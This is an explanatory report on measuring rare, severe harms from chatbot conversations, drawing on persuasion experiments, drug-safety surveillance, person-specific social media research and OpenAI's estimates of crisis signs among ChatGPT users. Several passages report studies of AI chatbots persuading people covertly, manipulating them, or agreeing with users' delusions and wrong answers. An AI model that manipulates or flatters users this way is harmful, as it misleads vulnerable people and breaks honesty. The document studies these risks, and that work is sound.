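Researchers can exclude people without intending to. Velez and colleagues' participants were registered voters who had given the state an email address, answered an invitation, completed surveys and stayed active for a month. Someone in the middle of a breakdown would probably have dropped out. Kallus warns that weighting the results cannot make up for such losses when people are missing for a reason nobody measured.

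Experiments can also miss rare harms because participants drop out. In the field experiment, 594 of the 3,160 participants did not complete the final survey. The response rate was about 81% in every group, which makes it less likely that dropout biased the estimate of the average effect. But if three of those 594 people had been badly harmed, that would be about 1 in 1,000 participants, and their absence would not noticeably change the response rates.

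Researchers exclude other people deliberately, because it would be unethical to assign someone with delusions to a chatbot that agrees with them. Researchers must also explain the risks, obtain consent and step in when a participant is in danger, so a well-supervised experiment may underestimate the risk of unsupervised use.

Leaving vulnerable people out protects them only during the experiment, because they can use the same chatbots at home without supervision. A more acceptable design would compare an ordinary chatbot with one that has additional safeguards. Nobody would receive anything riskier than what is already on sale, and the difference between the groups would show how much harm the safeguards prevent. Researchers could justify this while they were unsure whether the safeguards worked, but it would be harder to justify once they had good evidence that one version was safer. The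 study would still need hundreds of thousands of people if the harm were as rare as in the calculation above.

### What drug safety offers

Medicine faces the same difficulty. A new drug may go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, too few to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. Regulators and researchers therefore keep looking for harm after a drug is released, with methods that researchers could adapt to chatbots.

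The simplest method is to collect reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers tell a regulator about suspected side effects, and analysts look for combinations of drug and illness that appear more often than expected. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and it includes patients whom the trials left out. Complaints, lawsuits and published case reports provide similar information about chatbots, though less systematically.

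Reports cannot show how common a harm is. Most cases may go unreported, so 50 reports could represent 60 cases or 6,000. Publicity can make reports surge even if the number of cases stays the same. Analysts often do not know how many people were exposed, and they have no untreated group for comparison. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to judge how often a side effect occurs.

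AI companies could also search their own records for conversations that suggest a crisis. They know how many conversations took place, but not what users did afterwards. Automatic searches also produce false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis, and the search wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, there will be about ten false alarms for every real crisis.

A case-control study starts from the harm and works backwards. Researchers find people who have suffered it (the cases) and similar people who have not (the controls), and compare their earlier exposure. Suppose 60 of 200 people with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot heavily in the month before, compared with 30 of 200 controls. The odds of heavy use are 60 to 140 among the cases and 30 to 170 among the controls, which gives

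odds ratio = (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (30 ÷ 170) ≈ 2.4.

When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users would have about 2.4 times the risk of other people. The study needs only 400 people because researchers don't have to wait for rare cases to occur.

Nobody assigned the heavy use at random, however, and early symptoms may have led to it. If early symptoms explained the heavy use of 30 of the 60 heavy users among the cases, and the researchers reclassified those 30 as lighter users, the odds ratio would fall to 1. Memory can also distort the result, since a family looking for an explanation may recall chatbot use that another family would have forgotten. The choice of controls can distort it too. People from a clinic for older patients, for example, would probably use chatbots less than the cases did for reasons unrelated to psychosis.

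Account records would be more reliable than memory, and they would let researchers examine use before the first symptoms. But early signs of psychosis can be vague and begin months before a diagnosis, so researchers may not know how far back to look.

Staggered rollouts come closest to an experiment. Health services sometimes introduce a treatment in some regions before others, and software companies often release a new version to a fraction of their users first. Researchers can compare people who already have the treatment or new version with people still waiting, over the same weeks, so that seasonal changes and news events affect both groups. If a company chooses the order at random, the rollout is a randomised experiment. A service with 50 million users could have 25 million in each group, enough to detect the rise from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 if the harm occurred at those rates during the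 delay.

Without random selection, the early group may differ from the rest. Users who volunteer for a new version may already be heavier users, and the first countries to receive it may have better or worse mental health care. The comparison can also miss an effect if people who are waiting use a rival's chatbot or a friend's account. It ends when everyone has the new version, so it misses harms that take longer than the delay to develop. It also measures only the difference between two versions, so it would show no effect if both were equally dangerous.

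Companies would also need to learn which users came to harm. A company knows which version each user had, but hospitals and coroners hold most of the records of harm. Linking those records to users' account details or private conversations would require legal permission and strong protection for the people involved.

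## Do the effects of persuasion differ much between people?

If everyone responds to a message similarly, a small average effect means a small effect on each person. Researchers have tested whether responses differ mainly by comparing groups, such as Democrats with Republicans or older people with younger ones, and most of the differences they have found are modest. But two groups can have the same average effect even if the people within them respond very differently, and few studies have included the people who seem most at risk.

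### Opposed groups that move together

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues that when people encounter new information, groups that disagree usually move in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, their average opinions form parallel lines, which may be far apart. The book argues that backlash, the political science term for people hardening their views in response to opposing arguments, is rare. Many people expect backlash when they argue with political opponents. Political scientists often explain it by motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence so as to reach the conclusion they prefer.

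In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, under which everyone above a certain income pays the same percentage. Others read nothing. Both groups then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, although the estimate for Democrats is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

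Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is plainly false. The weak form is that information does not move different groups in opposite directions, and none of the experiments in the book contradicts it. Coppock finds differences mostly in the size of the effect and considers them too small to matter politically.

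The flat-tax result shows why others might disagree. Republicans already liked the policy more and moved about twice as far, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asks whether persuasion is really parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. Jamie Druckman adds that the book does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message.

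The hypothesis also excludes group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Several of the critics doubt that much real political communication lacks such cues. A chatbot that sets out the arguments for a policy is closer to what Coppock studied than a party advertisement is, unless users think the chatbot takes sides.

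### How much advertisements and audiences vary

Coppock and colleagues used the 59 advertising experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign to look directly for variation in effects. They compared attack advertisements with positive ones, primaries with the general election, and contested states with safe ones, and found no large differences. The average effect was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and they estimated that the true effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Most true effects would then lie within two standard deviations of the average, between −0.09 and 0.19 points.

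That is a small shift on a five-point scale, but the variation is larger than the average. The SD rose to 0.15 points when the researchers estimated separate effects by party and by whether people lived in a contested state. An effect two SDs above the average would then be 0.35 points, or seven times the average. Democrats also moved further in response to advertisements for their own side (0.11 points) than to those for the other side (−0.03), while Republicans responded about equally to both. So these experiments are good evidence against very large effects in any of the groups they compared, but weaker evidence that the effects are all similar.

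*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among messages in a larger collection of 617 advertisements, which mostly Democratic campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average effect on voting intentions ranged from 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race to 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2018. Individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. The researchers could rarely predict which ones would do best, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020.

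### What persuaders gain from targeting

Targeting is another way to look for differences between people, because it works only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half of voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. Advertisement X moves Democrats 4 points and Republicans 2, while Y moves Democrats 1 point and Republicans 4. Showing everyone X, the better of the two on average, moves opinion by 3 points, while showing X to Democrats and Y to Republicans moves it by 4. Targeting would gain nothing if X were the better choice for both parties.

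Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first tested many video advertisements, some about an immigration bill and others about universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a computer model to predict which advertisement would work best for which kind of person. More than 5,000 new participants then saw an advertisement picked at random, the one that had done best overall, or the one the model predicted would work best for them. A control group saw no advertisement.

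Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. For example, if the best advertisement moved people 3 points, a targeted one would move them about 5. Adding characteristics such as age and moral values brought no further gain. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies tested, and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

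Studies of AI have mostly found even less benefit from personal data. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.4 points on average. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best general message. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised messages.

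*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favourable to targeting, reporting small but consistent gains across four studies from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. The researchers estimated that tailoring would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated an advertisement as persuasive as having been persuaded, and getting a high rating is easier than changing someone's mind.

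These results suggest that a profile of someone's age, party and values is little help in predicting which argument will move them. People may still respond differently, because the traits that matter may not be in the profile. A chatbot without a profile can also adapt to what a person writes during the conversation, so when an experiment compares chatbots with and without profiles, both may be personalised to some extent.

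The average effect over a whole population can also be misleading when a persuader can choose the audience, because the effect on that audience may be different. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on voter mobilisation but did affect particular subgroups.

### Who moves further in AI conversations

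Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for differences between people in their Canadian and Polish election experiments. In Canada, trust in AI best predicted the size of the effect, which was larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age was the best predictor, and the effect was smaller among older people. The effects also varied with the policy issue. Participants discussed the issue that mattered most to them, so this variation could reflect either the issue or the people who chose it. Lin and colleagues had not planned any of these comparisons, so the results are more useful for suggesting patterns than for confirming them.

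They also studied a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and their starting position determined what the chatbot argued.

| Starting position | People | Comparison | Difference in support, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot arguing for "yes" against control | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
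| Neither extreme | 193 | Chatbot arguing for "yes" against chatbot arguing for "no" | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot arguing for "no" against control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The figure for people in the middle is the difference between the effects of two chatbots that argued opposite sides. Each may have moved people by only about 11 points, so the figure doesn't show that people in the middle moved furthest. Strong opponents seem to have moved about 9 points further than strong supporters, but chance could just about explain that gap. The two groups also heard opposite arguments, and the case for legalisation may have been more convincing. All three groups moved in the direction the chatbot argued, as Coppock would predict.

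*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is a larger test of whether trust matters. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with fairly low trust (one SD below the mean) lowered their confidence in the theory by 10.7 points more than the control group.

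Not every study finds this link. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither trust in AI nor AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work) predicted how much people were persuaded. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found no association between AI literacy and how much a conversation changed people's confidence in experts.

People can be harder to persuade when they are on guard, even if their general trust in AI stays the same. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that a chatbot can have instructions to persuade and may present evidence selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut persuasion by about 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI overall. The researchers decided at random who saw the warning, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison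 of trusting and distrusting people, who differ in many other ways. The result also means the same person may be easier to persuade in one situation than in another.

The evidence on other traits is less consistent. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference by age, education, religiosity or party. In one experiment the effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men, but three others showed no such difference. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-written scenarios designed to make distant policy risks feel closer. Older people and people with greater personal distress seemed to respond less, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most of the subgroup differences in Velez and colleagues' covert-persuasion experiment were similarly uncertain.

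How people think may matter more than who they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science and logic puzzles with an AI that sometimes argued for the wrong answer. People who enjoy thinking hard (those who scored high on "need for cognition") resisted persuasion best. Costello and colleagues found that people who were more open to evidence against their beliefs changed those beliefs more. Both findings could be true if careful thinkers are easier to convince with good evidence and harder to mislead, though the two studies measured different traits.

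### Differences within groups

Individuals can vary a great deal even if the comparisons between groups show little. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 333 people had the standard conversation about their conspiracy theory. Their confidence in it fell by 10.9 points on average, with a confidence interval from 8.65 to 13.11, which implies a standard error of about 1.13 points. The standard error of a mean is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people, so

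SD of the changes ≈ 1.13 × √333 ≈ 21 points.

The spread of the changes was therefore about twice their average. Some of this spread is noise, because people rarely give the same answer twice, but individual effects could still differ a lot. Of the people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it, which means they now thought the theory was more likely false than true.

Parallel movement between parties cannot rule out even extreme variation within them. Consider group B again, in which 200 of 10,000 people move 50 points and nobody else moves. Suppose half the group are Democrats and half are Republicans, with 100 of the movers in each party. Each party's average effect is then

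100 × 50 ÷ 5,000 = 1 point.

The two parties moved exactly in parallel, although 98% of their members did not move. Age or education groups would also move in parallel if the movers were spread evenly across them. Coppock's evidence is about group averages, so it fits this case as well as one in which everybody moves by 1 point.

Some outcomes also divide people sharply because they are all or nothing. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues picked the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had an AI argue for the wrong answer. 42% of the people who had a conversation with it switched answers. Across the experiment, each additional 10 percentage points of initial confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about a quarter.

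Experience with the AI made a large difference. Some participants learned the right answer after each of the four earlier questions. Among them, 67% accepted the AI's wrong answer on the last question if it had been right every time before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong every time. Among participants who got no feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. A comparison by age or party would miss this effect, because it depended on each person's recent history with the chatbot. Many real users also lack feedback, since someone who asks about a relationship or a diagnosis may not learn for months whether the advice was right.

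### People and outcomes outside the samples

There is much less evidence on loneliness and mental health than on politics. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no average effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. But participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. This does not show that lonely people are easier to harm, because the effects could be good or bad and the trial did not randomize the desire for connection. But it suggests that researchers who survey chatbot users should ask what they want from the chatbot as well as how old they are.

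Even research on manipulation has mostly avoided the settings that cause the most concern. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested conversations about finance, public policy and health, in which nobody could come to real harm. It leaves mental health, companionship, romance and techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that ethical concerns make realistic tests of manipulation difficult. It also notes that tens of millions of people say they use AI companions.

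The evidence supports modest differences in how much messages change the policy opinions of the kinds of people who take surveys. The average effect is therefore a reasonable guide to how far a message will move a large group of voters, and there is little sign of a large, easily identified group that AI can persuade at will. These studies provide very little evidence about severe harms because they covered hardly any of the people or outcomes involved.

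These studies also do not show that severe harms are concentrated in a few vulnerable people, but they could not have detected such a pattern if it existed. Suppose one adult in 1,000 is in an acute crisis and that such people join studies as readily as anyone else, which is unlikely. The three experiments that Costello and colleagues combined would then have included two or three of them. If a conversation moved each of them 50 points further than everyone else, the average effect would rise by 0.05 points.

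## Why do some media researchers reject the average as a summary?

Comparisons between groups cannot find people who respond unusually for reasons that nobody recorded. Since 2018, a team of Dutch media researchers has instead questioned the same teenagers dozens of times and estimated the effect of social media on each of them. Average effects are also small in this field, and the team concludes that the average describes few teenagers well. Their critics agree that people differ, but doubt that these studies can show by how much or who is affected.

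### Susceptibility to media

The work builds on a theory that Valkenburg and Peter set out in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (2013). To explain why thousands of studies had found only small or inconsistent effects, they proposed that media affect some people much more than others. They distinguished three kinds of susceptibility. Dispositional susceptibility comes from someone's personality, beliefs and mood, developmental from their maturity, and social from their family, friends and culture. For example, violent media seem to increase aggression more in children whose families accept physical violence.

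Susceptible people may also benefit more than others. In work summarised by CcaM, an Amsterdam research centre on children and media, Piotrowski and Valkenburg compare most children to dandelions, which cope almost anywhere, and a minority to orchids, which do badly in poor conditions and flourish in good ones. If these sensitive children's gains and losses offset each other, the average effect could be close to zero.

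In the model, susceptibility influences both which media people choose and how strongly they respond. Suppose 90% of people use a service for one hour a day, and each hour affects them by 1 unit. The other 10% are more susceptible. They use it for three hours a day, and each hour affects them by 3 units. An experiment that gave everyone one hour would find an average effect of 1.2 units, a quarter of it from the susceptible group. In ordinary use, the effect on each susceptible person would be 9 units, so the average would rise to 1.8 units and half of it would come from that group.

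The effects of media can then influence which media people choose next. A teenager with aggressive tendencies may pick violent media, become more aggressive and pick more of it. Valkenburg and Peter had strong evidence that people's dispositions predict which media they use. They had less evidence that dispositions change how people respond to media, and very little about the role of age.

### One estimate for each person

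A person-specific effect is an effect that researchers estimate separately for each individual from many repeated measurements. In its simplest form, they fit an equation like this to one teenager's reports:

happiness now = usual happiness + b × recent use + everything else.

Recent use is 1 if the teenager has used social media in the past hour and 0 otherwise. A teenager who averages 5.2 out of 7 after using it and 5.6 at other times has a b of −0.4. Researchers can estimate b, unlike the individual effect of a single conversation, but the moments after social media use may differ from other moments in other ways. For example, boredom may make a teenager both scroll and feel less happy.

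Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) studied 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Dutch school for *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. Six times a day for a week, the pupils reported on a phone app how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. After passive use, such as reading messages or looking at other people's posts, 46% felt better, 44% felt about the same and 10% felt worse. The average difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

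The 10% who felt worse were only six teenagers. Beyens and colleagues also ran separate analyses for Instagram and WhatsApp, and for how long the teenagers had used social media. Only two of their six analyses found clear evidence that the effects differed between teenagers.

A larger study, *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (2021), by Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues, followed 387 teenagers for three weeks and asked each for 126 reports. Social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88% of them, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%.

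The longest study found a much larger negative group. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, analyzed 44,211 daily diaries that 479 teenagers kept over 100 days. They looked at well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and classified 60% of the teenagers as experiencing consistently negative effects. Another 13.6% experienced both positive and negative effects. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram tended to have negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive or near-zero effects.

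The share of teenagers who seem worse off therefore ranges from 8% to 60%, partly because the first study compared moments within a day, while the diaries compared whole days. The 60% includes teenagers with negative results on two of the three measures and no effect on the third (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*). We can't treat any of these percentages as the share of teenagers whom social media harms.

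### The dispute over individual estimates

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) criticised this research in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, published in the journal *Meta-Psychology*. Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) replied in the same journal with *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*. Three of the four critics then reanalysed the 2020 study in a preprint, *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025).

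Johannes and colleagues argue that some variation in effects between people is almost inevitable, so finding it is unsurprising. When an average is close to zero, they think it more likely that most effects are close to zero than that large gains and losses cancel out. They want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then estimate how many people in the population have effects above that threshold.

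They illustrate this with the 2020 result for time spent looking at Instagram. Each extra five minutes went with an average rise in happiness of 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, and the effects had a standard deviation of 0.24. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of people have an effect between −0.41 and 0.53 points. Only about 0.007% would have an effect of a full point or more in either direction. (The critique prints 0.00007%, which seems to be the proportion with a percent sign added.)

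That last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that effects follow a bell curve. A sample of 60 teenagers is too small to show what happens to 7 people in 100,000. In group B, where 200 of 10,000 people move 50 points, the mean effect is 1 point and the standard deviation is 7. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about one person in 60,000 above 30 points, but the true figure is one in 50. The method is reasonable for common, moderate effects, but it could badly underestimate a rare, severe one.

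Vuorre and colleagues object that the individual estimates are too noisy to sort people into groups. A teenager's happiness in the 2020 study typically varied by about 1 point for reasons unrelated to social media. Each teenager completed about 35 reports, roughly 23 of them after passive use. From those reports alone, the margin of error on one teenager's b is

1.96 × 1.02 × √(1/23 + 1/12) ≈ 0.7 points.

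The effects on most of the teenagers were probably smaller than that. A multilevel model, which analyses everyone together, reduces the noise by pulling each estimate towards the group average. But this also makes the estimates less spread out than the true effects, so counting how many fall below a cut-off gives the wrong share for the population.

The reanalysis used a cut-off of 0.14 points, roughly the smallest change people notice on such a scale. The table shows its results beside the original ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

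| | Worse | Little or no change | Better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classification | 10% | 44% | 46% | not reported |
| The same teenagers, allowing for uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Estimate for the population | 22.8% (8.3–38.6) | 24.4% (16.5–36.6) | 52.9% (36.1–69.0) | not applicable |

The effect was clearly different from zero for only one of the 63 teenagers, and for that teenager it was positive. But the correction more than doubled the estimated share of the population who feel worse. So the study gives some evidence that a minority of teenagers feel worse after passive use, but almost none about which ones.

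Valkenburg and colleagues answer that their later studies collected enough reports to test each teenager separately. In one of these studies, browsing social media had an average effect of zero on well-being. The researchers classified 20% of the teenagers as having a negative effect, which was statistically significant for 5%, and another 20% as having a positive effect, which was significant for 3%. The method can also show that an average describes most people well. When they studied distraction, they found that social media increased it for 76% of teenagers.

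The researchers take 5% as a cautious estimate of how many young people social media affects negatively, which would be nearly four million American minors. In the study, 5% is about 19 of the 387 teenagers. But if browsing had no effect on anyone, testing each teenager separately at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about 10 significant negative results (2.5%) by chance. A multilevel model should produce fewer false positives than separate tests, so more than half of the 19 may be genuine, but the figure is a weak basis for a claim about four million people.

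The share of teenagers counted as affected also depends on the cut-off. The self-esteem study treated standardised effects smaller than 0.10 as little or no effect, and 12% of teenagers had a larger one. The later study of browsing used a cut-off of 0.05, and 40% had a larger effect. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so the cut-off may not explain the whole increase. Valkenburg and colleagues chose the cut-off before seeing the data, so they couldn't pick a convenient one afterwards, but they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed standard.

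Neither side can settle the question of cause with these data. Vuorre and colleagues object that the Dutch researchers often write about "effects" when they have measured associations. Teenagers might differ because they go online for different reasons, even if social media affected them all in the same way. According to Bernard, the 100-day study has a footnote saying that the research is descriptive and should not be used to draw conclusions about cause. Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, argue that depression may also affect how teenagers experience social media. In their diary study of 479 teenagers, those with depression posted and scrolled about as much as the others but reported feeling more insecure.

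Random assignment could help. An app could ask a teenager to avoid social media at randomly chosen times, which would make boredom equally common in both conditions. The same design could compare two versions of a chatbot over many conversations with one person.

The outcomes in all these studies are also mild. The teenagers in the first study were fairly happy, averaging 5.6 out of 7, and a negative effect usually meant feeling slightly less happy for a while. We would not learn much about severe harm from a larger study of the same kind, because the method needs an outcome that rises and falls many times in the same person, so nobody can use it to estimate a person-specific effect on suicide.

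### Suicide after news reports

Researchers can still detect effects on such outcomes by counting cases across a whole population. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after news coverage. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, deaths by suicide rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

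An attitude survey would almost certainly miss a 13% rise in suicides over four weeks. Suppose 12 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. A country of 50 million then has about 460 such deaths in four weeks, and a 13% rise adds 60, or one extra death for every 840,000 people. If the 42,357 people in the British AI experiments had lived through those four weeks, we would expect 0.05 additional deaths among them, and their average opinion about suicide might not change at all.

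National death records can reveal the rise because they include nearly everyone. Chance typically changes a count of 460 by about 21 (its square root), so 60 extra deaths would stand out. The date of a celebrity's death is also known and unrelated to the national suicide rate. The larger rise in deaths by the reported method is especially hard to explain as a coincidence, since an economic crisis, for example, would not be expected to increase deaths by that method more than others.

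The evidence is limited because researchers usually do not know whether the people who died had seen the coverage, and because the studies concentrate on celebrities whose deaths were heavily covered. For suicide reports in general, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear increase in suicides with each additional article. The danger therefore seems to depend on whom a story is about and how journalists tell it, and an average over all reports would hide those differences.

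### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so nearby villages could have very different reception for reasons unrelated to their politics. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used these differences to estimate the station's effect. Villages with better reception later had more people prosecuted for taking part in the violence. He attributed about 10% of participation to the station, or some 51,000 perpetrators.

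Much of the effect on militia violence came from spillovers, in which broadcasts heard in one village increased participation in neighbouring villages. Ordinary persuasion experiments cannot measure these spillovers. If people in the treatment group recruit people in the control group, violence rises in both, and the difference between them understates the effect.

Other researchers give the radio a smaller role. Straus (2007) examined where people could hear RTLM, when the violence began and what perpetrators said in interviews. He concluded that the broadcasts were not a primary cause of the genocide and mattered only in combination with the violence already under way. Many of the perpetrators described direct pressure from other men. Danning (2018) criticised measuring exposure by reception, because a village within range of a signal may have had few radios or listeners.

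These accounts partly agree. Even by the 10% estimate, about 90% of participation had other causes, and the broadcasts supported a campaign of killing that officials, soldiers and militias were organising. We can learn from Rwanda that a message may contribute to extreme violence when people are ready to organise it, but not how often the same message would do so in a peaceful country.

### Violent video games

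Claims about violent video games looked similar at first. After school shootings such as the one at Columbine High School in 1999, journalists and politicians pointed out that the killers had played them. Research had also found average effects on aggression. Valkenburg and Peter cite two meta-analyses from 2009 and 2010 that put the correlation at 0.08 and 0.19. One could argue that the games turn a few players into killers even though the average increase in aggression is small.

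Studies of actual violence gave that argument little support. Markey, Markey and French (2015), in *Violent Video Games and Real-World Violence*, compared American crime figures with game sales, searches for playing guides and the release dates of popular violent games. They found no sign that violent crime rose with any of these, and some signs that it fell. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed the evidence for a small link between violent games and milder aggression, such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to blame games for violent behaviour.

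The killers' gaming habits are also weak evidence by themselves, because most teenage boys play video games. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 41 school attackers in a 2002 report and found that only 12% had shown an interest in violent games. This figure doesn't prove that games are safe either, because some of the attacks dated from the 1970s and 1980s, when such games were less common.

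Crime figures cannot rule out a very rare effect. In a country with 15,000 homicides a year, chance alone typically changes the total by about 120, so ten additional deaths would not be detectable in the total. We can conclude that violent games do not cause a large share of serious violence, and that nobody has shown they cause even some of it.

### What separates the three cases

Average effects on attitudes or mild behaviour would have been a poor guide to any of these harms. Suicides rise after a celebrity's suicide, but a survey would probably find no effect. Video games had a measurable average effect on mild aggression, but researchers who looked for a rise in serious violence did not find one.

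The evidence is stronger for suicide reporting because researchers counted suicides and could compare the numbers before and after a sudden death. In Rwanda, researchers could compare violence in places that received the radio broadcasts with violence in places where hills blocked the signal. Researchers also counted serious violence when they studied games, but it did not rise when the theory predicted.

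The audiences in these cases also differed in how close they were to the harmful act. News of a celebrity's suicide reaches some people who are already considering suicide, and RTLM reached militias that were already killing. Hardly anyone who buys a violent game is planning a murder. This may explain why the results differ, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

A chatbot that talks with someone about suicide resembles the first case, because the person may already be considering the act they discuss. But chatbot conversations are private and happen at different times for different users, so researchers have no single date to check for a rise in deaths.

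### From social media to AI

Li and colleagues apply the critique of averages to AI. They argue that safety assessments neglect harms that build up over many individually acceptable replies, because a single dangerous answer is easier to notice. They draw on the theory of differential susceptibility and the 2020 study of Dutch teenagers to recommend that researchers report how individual users change as well as the average change. The same assistant might help one user reflect on a worry while encouraging another to keep asking for reassurance.

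They treat that possibility as a hypothesis and accept that the Dutch results do not establish a general causal effect. Conversational AI could also influence people more strongly than social media does, because a social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection and may remember what worked before. Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone has shown these differences make chatbots more harmful.

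Research on chatbots already shows how hard it can be to tell cause from effect. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Participants decided how much to use it, so feeling worse may have been a cause of heavy use rather than a result.

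Li and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by changing one feature at a time, such as the chatbot's memory or its tendency to agree. Researchers would also measure people before they start using the chatbot and follow them beyond a single session. This requires access to very personal conversations, and Li and colleagues warn that safety research must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

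The social media research supports Li and colleagues' warning about unreliable subgroup comparisons. Van der Wal and colleagues had 100 days of diaries from 479 teenagers, but they could not use age, gender or how clear a sense of self the teenagers had to reliably predict who would fall into the negative group. A study that follows a few hundred chatbot users for a month is unlikely to do better, even if it appears to find a vulnerable group.

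## What severe harms have been linked to AI conversations, and how common are they?

Chatbot companies and hospitals can look for rare harms among far more people than a diary study can. They have found signs of delusions, suicidal plans and unhealthy dependence in a very small share of users, but on a service as large as ChatGPT that can be a million people. These counts include people who would have been unwell even without a chatbot, so they do not measure how many people AI has harmed.

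### Signs of crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show possible signs of three problems. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the same figure the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses for its conversions.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
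|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The figure for users includes only those who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

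OpenAI checked its definitions of these problems with clinicians and used an automated system to flag conversations that fit them. Some of these flags will be false alarms. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 are really psychotic or manic, and the system detects 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, the reported rate will be 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and nearly half of the flagged users will be neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimates are also from October 2025, and both the models and the number of users have changed since.

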